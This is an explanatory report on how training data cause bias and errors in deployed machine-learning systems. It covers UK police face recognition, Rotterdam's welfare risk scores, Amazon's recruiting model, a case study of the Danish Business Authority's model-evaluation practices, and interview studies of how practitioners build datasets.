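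False matches mainly affect the people in the database, who may become suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with. The Home Office says that a trained user and an investigating officer check every candidate, and that no decision relies on the software alone. These checks should catch many mistakes, but the laboratory did not test how well they work.

Police had known about the bias for more than a year before the Home Office admitted it, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces had successfully argued against a measure to address it, complaining that they were getting fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, learned of the problem only days before the results came out and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition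 technology report* (2025).

The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. It might have reduced the problem sooner by updating the old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police were using version 5.5, released in 2020, when the maker had reached version 5.9.

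### Is the training data to blame?

The laboratory's test cannot show whether the training data caused these errors, because the researchers measured only the software's output. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists several possible causes. If a group is rare in the training data, an algorithm may score different people from that group as too similar, which leads to false matches even in good photographs. Missed matches depend more on the photograph. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or that no one has adjusted for a very tall person, can cause them regardless of the training data.

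Training a system on too many examples of a group might also cause bias. Essex Police paused its live face-recognition cameras after a study found racial bias, and Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* mentions overtraining on the faces of Black people as a possible reason. In a separate test of the same technology by the National Physical Laboratory, the system was most likely to match Black men correctly and least likely to match white men correctly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overtraining is a reasonable guess. Experts expect that changing the settings would help, but an improvement would not confirm that overtraining caused the bias.

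Newer face recognition algorithms are far more accurate overall. Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, says in the presentation *Face Recognition* that a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old and the new picture is good enough. His caveats include twins and demographic differences. At a fixed threshold, one algorithm falsely matched two men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons when both were born in Poland, and about once in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana.

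Mistaken face recognition had been linked to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In one case, police held a woman for 11 hours over a carjacking, although she was eight months pregnant and the suspect in the surveillance footage was not. Human review also failed to catch the error. US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition in its stores, partly because false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

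### Rotterdam's training data

Outsiders can better explain a model's behavior when they obtain its training data. Rotterdam scored welfare recipients on their risk of fraud from 2017 to 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED used freedom of information law to get the code, the model and the training data, according to *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a website where visitors can try the model. Global Voices' *Undertones* adds that the city handed over the training data by accident.

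The files included the length of a person's last romantic relationship, whether they played sports, how often they had emailed the city, and a caseworker's opinion of their ability to influence others. A reader can question such columns without understanding the model. The model gave higher scores to women, parents, younger adults and people with limited Dutch. Language skill can act as a proxy for ethnicity, and a caseworker's opinion can introduce prejudice into the inputs even if the labels are correct.

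Higher scores alone do not prove that the model was wrong more often about these groups, because that depends on how many people in each group had broken the rules. But experts told Lighthouse Reports that the model was only marginally better than picking people at random, so its accuracy did little to justify the differences. The city had already stopped using the model, so the case does not show whether better data would have fixed it. Amsterdam's Smart Check suggests that leaving out the doubtful columns might not have been enough.

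### Amazon's recruiting model

Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in 2018, citing people familiar with the project, that Amazon had tried to repair a model for ranking job applicants. A team at the company began building the software in 2014. It gave applicants one to five stars and was trained on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that its recruiting software did not rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the programs neutral to these terms, but the models still favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on men's CVs. Amazon could not rule out that the software would discriminate in other ways, and it disbanded the team by early 2017.

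The verbs worked like the unlabelled cues in Wang and colleagues' photographs. Besides bias, the project failed because the software often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, which suggests that the CVs and labels contained too little information about who would do the work well. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

### Evidence from outside the model

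An auditor who sees only a model's answers can measure a disparity but often cannot explain it. Obermeyer and colleagues write that without access to the training data, the label and the prediction method, researchers "can only guess" at the mechanism. Even with a dataset, different explanations may fit equally well. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of visa application records, which could look the same whether or not an applicant's religion influenced the decision.

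Auditors can narrow down the explanations by submitting pairs of cases that differ in one detail, as the registry could with its letters. But Kusner and Loftus point out that few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so such a test can miss much of the discrimination. It also does not show whether the model learned the association from its training data or someone wrote a rule with the same effect.

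Regulators can demand records that researchers cannot. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. Her office alleged that Earnest had trained its lending model on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions and had failed to test it for unequal effects. It also said that one input, the average default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. This is a rare case of a public authority criticising both the labels and the inputs of a credit model. Because the parties settled, no court tested the allegations.

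Job applicants are in a weaker position. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected each time. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue an age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. So many rejections are a good reason to investigate, but the applicants need records that only Workday and its customers hold to find out whether the training data, an employer's settings or something else caused them.

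## A case study of the Danish Business Authority

Asatiani and colleagues studied the Danish Business Authority with inside access that most auditors lack. The Authority is a government agency with about 700 employees that keeps a register of roughly 809,000 companies and receives some 292,000 annual statements a year. Its work is much like that of the invented registry. Its staff want accurate models, but they must also answer for their decisions in public and sometimes in court.

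The agency opened a Machine Learning Lab in 2017. Case workers typically bring the lab a problem, and its data scientists build a prototype. A steering committee decides whether to put the model into use, and outside consultants install and maintain it. The case workers have to check that the model keeps giving correct answers.

### Eight projects

The researchers held 21 interviews with 14 people between August 2018 and October 2020. One researcher, a doctoral student who spent about every other working day at the agency, kept field diaries from September 2017. The team also read project records and checked the agency's code repository to confirm which type of model each project used.

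| Project | What the software produces | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Probability that a company's founding document is signed | Neural network |
| Sector Code | Likely industry, from a company's description of its activities | Neural network |
| Company Registration | Probability that a new company will commit fraud | Boosted trees |
| Bankruptcy | Probability that a company will go bankrupt | Boosted trees |
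| Auditor's Statement | Probability that asset valuations break the rules | Random forest |
| Land and Buildings | Probability that property accounts break the rules | Random forest |
| ID Verification | Text from the machine-readable part of an identity document | Ready-made software library |
| Recommendation | Suggested content for visitors to the agency's website | Not yet chosen |

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. None of the first six models is a single tree or a short formula, so a person could not easily trace how any of them turns an input into an output.

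### Labels, test cases and gaps

*Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020), a companion article for managers, has the fullest description of the training data. Domain experts labelled many examples by hand for both the signature detector and the fraud model. A data scientist, called Steven in the article, mentioned about 6,000 labelled documents. He did not name the model, but he probably meant the signature detector, which works with scanned documents.

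The lab kept some of these documents out of training and used them for testing. Staff made sure that the test documents had a fair distribution of outcomes, then asked domain specialists whether the documents gave an accurate picture.

These two aims can conflict. Suppose 5% of founding documents lack a signature, and a model flags 95% of those but also 5% of the signed ones. On a test with equal numbers of signed and unsigned documents, 95% of its flags are right. In a typical batch of 2,000 documents, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 unsigned ones but wrongly flags 95 of the 1,900 signed ones, so only half of its flags are right. An even mix is therefore useful for testing whether the model recognises each outcome, but a realistic mix is needed to estimate how much work its mistakes will cause.

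Hand labelling is also more reliable for some questions than for others. An expert can see whether a document is signed, but has to rely on an investigation or a suspicion to label a company as fraudulent, so the fraud labels can have the same bias as the invented restaurant files. About a quarter of the sector codes in the register were wrong. If the lab had trained a model on them without checking, the model would have learned from many false labels.

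Asatiani and colleagues also advise organizations to look for gaps in their training data and either fill them or limit the model's use. In their hypothetical example, an organization whose data cover only small firms should either add data on larger firms or use the model only for small ones.

### Batch retraining instead of online learning

The agency rejected online learning. The lab trains a model on a chosen dataset, freezes it, and accepts that it will not improve until staff retrain it. A frozen model gives the same output for the same input every time, so staff can test it before use and later reproduce a disputed result. An online model may give a different output for that input a month later, and by then it may have picked up a bias that nobody saw in the original data.

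Suppose case workers at the registry fall behind and close hundreds of files unread as "no fraud". An online model would immediately start learning that such companies are safe. With batch retraining, reviewers could remove those files before the model trained on them, if they noticed the problem.

The disadvantage is that fraud patterns drift. Daniel, a case worker who used the fraud model, recalled a period when many bakeries committed fraud. He said that looking for bakeries no longer made sense because the same people were now selling flowers or making computers. Other departments still kept asking for a model that would find more cases exactly like an old case.

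This kind of drift can sharply reduce the number of frauds found. Suppose 20% of bakeries and 2% of florists are fraudulent, and a model trained on these cases assigns the registry's 100 yearly checks to bakeries. Those checks find about 20 frauds. If the fraudsters then move and the two rates swap, 100 checks of bakeries find about two.

Online learning would only partly help. The model would soon learn that bakeries had become safer, because checks on them would find no problems, but it would learn nothing new about florists until some of them were checked. A few random checks would reveal the change among florists sooner, however the registry trains its model.

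Daniel also wanted a model that would point out suspicious areas nobody had thought of. A model trained on labelled fraud is poorly suited to this because it flags companies that resemble known cases.

Asatiani and colleagues recommend avoiding online learning when an organization has to explain its model's behaviour. The study did not compare online and offline learning on the same task, so this advice rests on reasoning and on the agency's experience with one of them. The reasoning seems sound for a public authority that makes contested decisions. It would be weaker for the agency's website recommendations, where a bad suggestion does little harm.

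### Deciding when to retrain

Data scientists and case workers met regularly to discuss how the models were performing and what new kinds of data were coming in. The meetings took time, but both sides learned from them. William, a case worker without a technical background, said that training the model and seeing its output had helped him understand it much better.

The agency later turned these discussions into a formal procedure. *X-RAI* (Nagbøl and Müller, 2020) describes three sets of questions that staff use after deciding what a model is for.

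1. Before launch, staff write an evaluation plan. It names the people who will attend evaluation meetings, sets the date of the first meeting and says how often they will meet. It also covers who will label new data, what this will cost, what counts as good or bad performance, and when to retrain the model or switch it off.
2. During use, a case worker who would normally do the model's task checks a set of its answers. The group then decides whether to keep the model, retrain it or shut it down.
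3. If they choose retraining, staff record the suspected cause, such as a new law or a changed form, and decide which old examples they can reuse. They also note any suspected bias, for instance against an industry, a gender or a type of business.

The procedure became mandatory for all the lab's models. By 2020 staff had tried the evaluation plan on eight models, but the retraining form on only two. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly recommends that government agencies specify how they will detect drift, what will trigger a review and how they will retrain.

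One evaluation question concerns how many cases the staff checked, with a note to find a minimum. The number affects whether the registry can detect a decline in a model's performance. Suppose half of a fraud model's flags were right at launch, and the registry wants to notice if this falls to 40%. With 100 checked flags, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a drop of that size could easily be chance. The registry would need to check about 200 flags to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop. Even then, it would learn nothing about the frauds that the model had not flagged.

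Labelling new examples can take longer than evaluating old ones. If 5% of documents are unsigned, a collection of 6,000 contains about 300 unsigned ones. To find another 300, experts would have to review another 6,000 randomly chosen documents, which would take 100 hours at one minute each. Nagbøl and Müller also warn that rare outcomes make labelling slow and expensive.

Using case workers as judges has a further weakness. If they share a prejudice with the people who labelled the training data, they will tend to approve the model's biased answers. The procedure lets them record suspected bias, but this doesn't help when nobody suspects it.

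### The wooden toy and the other limits

An outside tester gave the signature detector a picture of a wooden toy animal, and the model classified it as a signed document. The lab had trained the model only on scans and photographs of documents, so its output for anything else was unpredictable. Staff then added a filter that rejects non-document images before they reach the detector.

The filter limits the inputs to the kind of image that the training data cover, but it may let other images through. *Designing a Risk Assessment Tool for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Nagbøl, Müller and Krancher) lists a document filter among the agency's AI systems. If this is the same filter, it can make mistakes, and someone has to control its training data too.

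The agency used third-party software for the identity documents. The software read photographs poorly when they were at an angle, so the lab improved the results by rotating them first. An organization that buys a model may have no control over the model's training data, but it can often improve the inputs.

Case workers could also adjust the threshold at which some models flagged a case, and they could "mute" a model whose output was not useful to them. After they muted one model for this reason, the lab took it down for retraining. Jason, a team leader at the lab, thought these controls had helped a lot in getting staff to accept the models.

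However, movable thresholds make bias harder to control. The Amsterdam trial suggested that someone who raises a threshold to reduce the workload could create a gap between groups without changing any training data. The agency's evaluation form includes the threshold's history and the reason for any change, which would at least help staff trace such a gap.

The agency also divided its work among many small models, so that a fault in one would do limited damage to the rest. Jason called this "feeding the dragon one little biscuit at a time".

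The last limit was that a case worker always verified the decision an AI model suggested, according to Asatiani and colleagues. Jason gave a legal reason for keeping people involved. If the agency dissolves a company and the owner goes to court, the agency has to justify the case worker's decision, not the model's suggestion. He still wanted staff to be able to explain the models that had influenced them.

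Human review may catch fewer errors than this implies. The 2020 article describes case workers checking documents that the detector classified as incomplete or could not classify with confidence. Documents with an apparently valid signature moved on to the next stage of processing. The model wrongly accepted the wooden toy, and staff may not find such errors unless they also check a sample of accepted documents.

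### The signature detector and the fraud model

Asatiani and colleagues claim that these limits let an organization choose from a wider range of models. The limits reduce the harm an opaque model can do, although they do not make it easier to explain, so the organization can give up some explainability in return for accuracy.

The clearest example is the signature detector, a neural network. Nobody can say in useful terms why it classified a particular document as unsigned. But when a customer asks why the agency rejected a document, the case worker can look at the document and answer that the signature is missing, without needing to understand the model.

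A case worker cannot tell by looking at a new company that it will commit fraud. The agency therefore wanted an algorithm for the fraud model that could show which factors mattered most. The lab compared several types of model, and boosted trees ranked first. James, the lab's chief data scientist, said they had decided against a deep neural network because it would be too complex to explain.

The 2020 article calls the resulting fraud model explainable, but the 2021 paper cites boosting as a technique that makes decision trees far harder to explain. The descriptions are compatible only if "explainable" means that software can list the most important factors, which requires much less than understanding how the model reaches its results. IRCAI's *Danish Business Authority (DBA) Fraud Detection*, a register entry based on European Commission data, describes a system that analyses complex interactions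 among 224 parameters. If this is the same model or a successor, a list of important factors would leave out most of what it does.

The agency's practice therefore supports a narrower claim, that staff were comfortable with a fully opaque model when they could check its answer at a glance. Asatiani and colleagues set similar conditions: an opaque model must not put people in more danger, must not break a law that requires explanations, and must have limited effects and an output that people can control. The fraud model meets the last condition less easily, and its hidden biases could do more harm.

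### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the assumption that organizations have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. In a 2019 article, she urged them to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Asatiani and colleagues discuss her argument about the "Rashomon set", which consists of all the models that predict almost as well as the best one:

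error of the model ≤ lowest achievable error + ε

Here ε is a difference too small to matter in practice. When outcomes are uncertain and training data are limited, a great many models usually meet this condition. They can differ widely in form, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough for people to understand.

Suppose the registry's best opaque model has an error rate of 10% and a readable one has 10.5%. On a test of 2,000 files, chance typically moves a measured error rate by √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The registry would have trouble telling which model was better, and would have little reason to prefer the opaque one.

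D'Amour and colleagues treated this abundance of similar models as a danger, because ordinary tests cannot show which will behave badly in new conditions. Rudin sees it as an opportunity, because the organization can choose a model that people can inspect. A readable fraud model might have shown a large penalty for bakeries, and Daniel could then have told the lab that the rule was out of date. But reading a model does not reveal everything, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check.

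The agency's experience gives some support to Rudin's argument. According to the 2020 article, the demand for transparency reduced accuracy only negligibly in most cases. But the main example is the choice of boosted trees over a neural network, and boosted trees are not interpretable in Rudin's sense. A better test would have compared boosted trees with a single small decision tree or a short list of weighted factors, using the same files.

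Her argument is less convincing for images, because a rule about individual pixels would tell a case worker very little, even if someone could write it down. Nagbøl and colleagues note that deep networks may be drastically better than simple statistical models on images or text. The signature detector is therefore a reasonable exception, and the agency had most reason to look for simpler alternatives to the models that use company records.

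Asatiani and colleagues warn managers not to adopt an opaque model before making a serious effort to find an interpretable one. They say that finding one is more valuable than putting limits around an opaque model. They also recommend "gray-box" models, in which designers build known principles into the structure and let the data determine the rest. For instance, the Danish Business Authority could require that a larger unpaid tax bill never lower a company's fraud score.

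### How much the study can show

The study describes well how an organization can combine controls on data with other limits, but it provides much weaker evidence that the controls work. The researchers did not report error rates before and after the agency added the document filter or retrained a model, and they did not compare errors between groups of companies. They also did not measure how much accuracy the agency gained by using opaque models. When they describe the agency as successful, they mainly mean that it put models into use and that staff found them acceptable and useful.

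Much of the evidence is what employees said. Nine of the 14 people interviewed worked in the lab and had built the models. Only two were internal case workers, and both worked on company registration. The researchers did not interview any companies that a model had flagged. They checked some statements against the diaries and the code, which is a strength, but these checks are better for establishing what type of model the lab used than for finding a bias that nobody at the agency had noticed.

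An agency with fewer data scientists, or whose case workers had no time for meetings, might not be able to copy the procedure. The researchers looked for an organization with advanced skills and a commitment to explainable systems, and a senior manager helped them arrange the first interviews. Other Danish public bodies have had less success, and none of the country's four attempts to develop models for child protection services led to full use.

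The researchers acknowledge that they studied a single public body and could not examine long-term effects. They also found no discussion of what the agency should refuse to use its models for, probably because the law already defined the models' purposes. A private firm would have to decide this for itself.

### Later work on the agency

The agency kept developing its procedures with the same university. By the time Nagbøl and colleagues described their risk assessment tool, the agency had 22 AI systems in use. The researchers had tested the tool on systems that check claims for Covid-19 compensation. To use the tool, case workers describe the consequences of right and wrong predictions, and data scientists document the training data and test for bias. The two groups then meet to assess the model.

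The agency can put a model into use only if the group answers yes to every question in the final part, including whether the model is free from discriminatory biases. Nobody can be certain of this, as Çapkurt argued about Amsterdam, so in practice the group has to decide how much evidence is enough.

Nagbøl and colleagues say they could not compare the harm with and without the tool. They also warn that an organization may feel falsely secure if it assesses a model once and then ignores drift. *The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, 2025) describes how the agency evaluates systems that worked well at launch but may become inaccurate or biased.

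This later research is not fully independent of the agency. According to IT University of Copenhagen records, the agency contributed DKK 1,288,388 to Nagbøl's doctoral project, which ran from 2018 to 2022, and DKK 956,657 to the follow-up project from 2022 to 2024, for a total of about €300,000. Nagbøl also helped design the procedures that he and his colleagues then evaluated. The 2021 paper discloses the shared funding of the doctorate, and these ties do not mean that the findings are wrong. But an outside team with access to the models could test the results more convincingly.

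### Would it work in a private firm?

Asatiani and colleagues believe their recommendations apply equally to private companies, although they expect many companies to be satisfied with less thorough controls. Penttinen, who co-wrote the study, tells managers in *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety* that the approach lets organizations safely expand their use of advanced AI. This claim is stronger than the study supports. He also cites a 2024 paper that applies the idea of an envelope to data security in simpler automation systems, which is a different problem from controlling what a model learns.

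A private firm could copy the agency's data controls fairly directly by labeling examples by hand, holding some back for testing, freezing each version and letting staff mute a bad model. Whether this would be enough depends on the task. An insurer that uses a model to find missing signatures is in much the same position as the agency. A lender that uses one to predict who will repay has a task closer to that of the fraud model, because its staff cannot check the answer by looking at the application. It also has selective labels, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

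## Interviews and fieldwork on how datasets are made

The Danish Business Authority had its own lab, case workers with time for meetings, and a university partner. Most people who build datasets have less help. Researchers who interviewed them, or watched them work for months, describe how they make training data when time and money are short.

### What practitioners say goes wrong

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 people who were building models for fields such as health, farming, credit and wildlife protection. The Google researchers spoke to each person for about 75 minutes between May and July 2020, looking for "data cascades", in which a problem in the data causes a chain of harm that appears later. Forty-nine of the 53 people (92%) described at least one cascade, and 24 described two or more.

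One team in India predicted where poachers would strike. Patrollers told the team that the locations were wrong, and the team then learned that its data left out most past attacks. There were few patrollers, so bad predictions could have drawn them away from places where poachers were active.

The table shows what set off the cascades.

| Cause | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
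|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable physical conditions | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organizations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

Physical conditions include wind that moves a traffic camera and dust on a lens. Some models for detecting eye disease were trained on spotless images and failed when real images had small specks. These problems took the longest to emerge, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after launch. The regional differences are based on few participants. For example, conflicting rewards affected eight of the 14 participants in Africa and two of the 16 in the US.

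The 92% figure is the share of people who had seen a cascade, not the share of projects that had one. Someone who had worked on seven projects, each with a 30% chance of a cascade, would have about a 92% chance of having seen at least one. The researchers also found participants partly through personal contacts, and the pandemic kept them from watching anyone work. Above all, a developer who blames the data for a failure may be mistaken, and nobody retrained these models on better data to check. The interviews are good evidence that developers commonly have trouble with data, but they can't establish how often poor data caused the harm or how much of that harm better data would have prevented.

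### Why data work is undervalued

The paper's title comes from a participant who worked on healthcare in India. New models bring publications and job offers, but improvements to a dataset are hard to track and therefore to reward. Clients expected "magic", so some teams tuned their models to look good in demonstrations. University courses mostly used clean, ready-made datasets, although 74% of the participants had to collect data from scratch.

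Sambasivan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the usual scores, which measure how well a model fits its dataset but reveal little about how well the dataset fits the world. Suppose one employee at the registry spends a month correcting restaurant labels in the training data while another spends it tuning the model. If the test labels keep the old errors, correcting the training labels may lower the test score, and tuning the model may raise it. A manager who looks only at the score will then reward the second employee when the first deserved it.

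People who record the data often have even less reason to take care. Nurses, patrollers and farmers usually recorded data on top of their own jobs. One community health worker in India had stopped trying because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month however good the data were. In another Indian health project, 25 to 30% of the recordings were too short to use because doctors did not want to run the test for long enough.

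Higher pay does not always improve data quality. Some field workers made up data when they were paid per task or not at all, and large payments sometimes led people to collect too many examples of one kind. One participant had more success by showing field staff the quality of their data as they entered it. Sambasivan and colleagues want employers to count data work in promotions, as they already do with good software engineering. That seems sensible, though the study did not test it.

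Teams at large technology companies had similar priorities. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and collected 267 anonymous survey responses. Most interviewees said their teams considered data collection the most important place to address unfairness, while researchers were mainly offering them new algorithms. The interviewees wanted help deciding which data to collect, and how much from each group. People who volunteer for a study of fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the results may overstate demand for this help.

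In the studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed, researchers still most often adjusted the output of a finished model and gave less attention to earlier stages.

### Expert labels at an American hospital

Developers who lack knowledge of a field often ask experts to label the data, then treat those labels as the "ground truth", or correct answers. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied a large US hospital that was considering tools built this way. For 11 months in 2019, they followed 23 medically trained managers who were evaluating five tools for reading medical images. They observed 31 meetings and conducted 22 interviews.

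All five tools had high published scores, and all five disappointed the managers in trials at the hospital.

| Tool | Source of the original labels | Published score | Standard in the hospital's trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, from hand X-rays | Average of three radiologists | 0.989 | Average of two radiologists | Went forward |
| Urgent cases, from chest X-rays | Four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97 | Two radiologists in agreement | Went forward |
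| Brain tumour outlines | One of four experts, with a specialist's approval | 0.79 to 0.91 | One radiologist | Went forward |
| Breast cancer, from mammograms | Biopsies | 0.93 | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |
| Breast cancer, from ultrasound | Biopsies or one-year follow-up | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |

The scores are AUCs, except for the tumour tool, where the score measures how far two outlines overlap.

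To understand the poor results, the managers compared how the labellers had worked with how radiologists normally work. Radiologists compare a new scan with the patient's earlier ones, and in this field it is malpractice not to. In the mammogram study, the radiologists had judged each image without the earlier ones, so that people and software would have the same information. The ultrasound tool received two cropped images and none of the patient's clinical details. Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that labels capture what experts decided ("know-what") but not how they decided it ("know-how").

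The managers also began to doubt the experts' decisions. Research cited in the paper finds diagnostic errors in 10 to 20% of cases. A tool that copied the radiologists' mistakes could therefore score higher than a more accurate one, as a biased model can at the registry.

This explanation fits some of the tools better than others. The makers of the two breast cancer tools had used biopsies, which are stronger evidence than a radiologist's opinion, but the hospital relied mostly on opinions when it tested the tools. Some of the apparent errors may therefore have been the radiologists', and one manager said that both the mammogram tool and the radiologists had been wrong in many cases. Moving the tools to a new hospital may also have mattered, as it did for Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model. Nobody had tested the bone-age tool outside the hospital where its makers developed it. Because the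 study looked at how managers reason, it cannot show which of these causes was responsible.

The three tools that went forward had all learned from experts' opinions rather than from the best labels. The managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that even a flawed tool would help. They tolerated errors from the chest tool because it only changed the order in which doctors read the X-rays.

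In a later article for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise buyers to look beyond reported performance and find out what the developers used as ground truth. A registry could ask a supplier whether "fraud" in its training data meant a conviction or a caseworker's suspicion, and the answer might make a trial of the tool unnecessary.

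### Recruiters' judgment in a hiring model

For *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman spent two years studying a team that built a hiring model for a large international organization. The developers wanted to get experts "out the loop" and predict from data alone who would do well. During the work, developers and experts had to think about how they each arrived at what they knew. The developers alternated between excluding and including the experts' knowledge, and eventually combined it with machine learning.

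The earlier paper *Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) describes how judgment can enter a hiring model through the training data. The study draws on 726 hours of observation over seven months and 32 formal interviews at a multinational company that received more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee positions. The company asked more than 350 trainee candidates and 40 of its best employees to play computer games that measured their skills and traits. The software then scored each new applicant by how closely they matched the best employees.

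The company hoped this would remove personal bias, but it had picked the 40 employees by their performance appraisals. If those appraisals came from managers, as they do in most companies, the managers' preferences became part of the label. The company had also hired all 40, so the data had the selective-label problem.

Under the old process, assessors had tended to choose extraverted candidates, yet the data showed that the best employees were less extraverted than the average employee. The personnel department took this as proof of bias. The department may have been right, but with 40 people the margin of error on an average trait score is about 0.3 standard deviations, so a modest difference could be due to chance.

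After launch, people also used their own judgment, with recruiters departing from the fixed cut-off and managers overruling the scores. Some applicants learned to game the test. The data scientists blamed the users. These findings are preliminary, and the paper studies what people considered fair, so it does not establish whether the model chose better trainees than the recruiters had.

Van den Broek (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence at Work*, followed a vendor of hiring software and its main client for three years and found that work on the data remained critical throughout, including after launch.

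### Experts who revised their own answers

Working with a model can also lead experts to correct their labels. Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, studied three projects through 15 interviews with 11 people. An Australian tax agency wanted to predict who would fall behind on land tax, and an Australian hospital wanted to detect sepsis in its emergency waiting room. A US conglomerate wanted to check the safety policies of about 80,000 new contractors a year.

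In all three, people who knew the field explained it to the data scientists, often with the help of a go-between. At the tax agency, for example, the data scientists needed to know whether three late payments meant high risk. The data scientists explained the model in return, and the tax staff realised they should record their conversations with taxpayers in more detail. The health worker in Sambasivan and colleagues' study had no comparable reason to record data well.

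In the clearest case of correction, at the conglomerate, an expert who had written the criteria for judging contractors took a blind test against an early version of the model. When their answers differed, a data scientist pointed to the relevant passage, and the expert admitted the mistake. The company later let reviewers override the model's answers and comment on them, so the data scientists could use the corrections to improve it.

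The tax agency changed both its assumptions and its practice. Some people under 35 had not paid despite repeated letters, and the data suggested that they had moved without updating their address. The agency switched to email, and more of them paid on time.

Nurses at the hospital were too busy to make the regular waiting-room checks that the official procedure required, though the developers had assumed they did. Interviews alone can mislead a curator in such cases. Someone who asked how the hospital detected sepsis might well have heard about the checks, and then assumed that if a symptom wasn't recorded, a nurse had looked for it and found nothing.

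Letting a model change the experts' minds is also risky, because their agreement with the model rises whether they have corrected an error or merely deferred to it. The contractor expert could tell which had happened by rereading the document. A caseworker who changes a label to "fraud" because of a high score has no such check, as the Danish agency's staff knew from their fraud model. The registry could reduce the risk by having a second caseworker judge the file without seeing the score.

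The study also relies mainly on people who built or managed the systems. The researchers interviewed none of the triage nurses, and the sepsis model had only completed a pilot. The paper is better evidence of how teams exchanged knowledge than of how much more accurate the models became.

### Gaps between teams

Recent interviews suggest that experienced organizations still struggle with these problems. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organizations between April and June 2026 for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. Nine of the practitioners worked on cars or other safety-critical systems, and others worked on telecommunications, industrial automation and language models.

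Different teams managed the data sources, the models and the checks, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain. An error could pass through several stages that each looked correct. When a self-driving car did something wrong, engineers found it hard to tell whether the images, the training data or the model had caused it.

One engineer described laser scans in which annotators had put road markings in the wrong place. A script could not catch these errors, and there were too many scans for people to check, so the team trained a model on the labels and reviewed the scans on which its loss was unusually high. Like confident learning, this method misses mistakes that annotators make consistently.

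Another participant explained how a large dataset can lack the most important cases. The company collected crash data with equipment inside the vehicle, and the most severe crashes destroyed that equipment. A team could study 10,000 crashes and still miss the worst 10%, which by the participant's estimate accounted for 95% of fatal accidents. The participant used artificial scenarios to cover some rare cases.

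Opinions on artificial data varied with the task. One participant warned that examples generated from a few real ones stay close to them, so they enlarge the dataset without clarifying the boundaries between classes. Another trusted artificial depth measurements more than real outdoor ones, because the real ones were unreliable and the artificial ones were exact.

AI agents can save notes from earlier work and use them later, and there may be no team looking after this data. One participant's coding agent began to respond strangely after its stored memory became corrupted, and it recovered when someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. Careful curation of the training data would not have prevented this. Only three participants discussed agents' memory in depth, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

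People who prepare data for language models also disagree about what good data are. Gopinath and colleagues cite interviews with ten such practitioners at one organization. They prioritized quality but had no shared definition of it, and they often judged a dataset by looking through some examples. A registry with a few thousand old letters for fine-tuning could do better by writing down what makes a good reply before anyone selects letters.

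The 2026 study has several common weaknesses. Its interview sample was small and recruited through the researchers' professional networks, one researcher did all the coding, and companies partly funded the work. It also does not measure how much organizations spend on training data or how many people they assign to it. Practitioners can report that data work is understaffed, but a manager who wants to know what a reliable label costs would have to record the hours spent producing it, including the hours experts take from their other work.

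### Datasheets

Written records can carry knowledge from one team to another. A US robotics team in Sambasivan and colleagues' study lost four months of medical data because its records lacked basic details and its collaborators had changed the format without understanding the context. A team that studied fish farming took much better notes. One note, which recorded the time of a lunch break, helped explain a fault in the data and saved a large part of the dataset.

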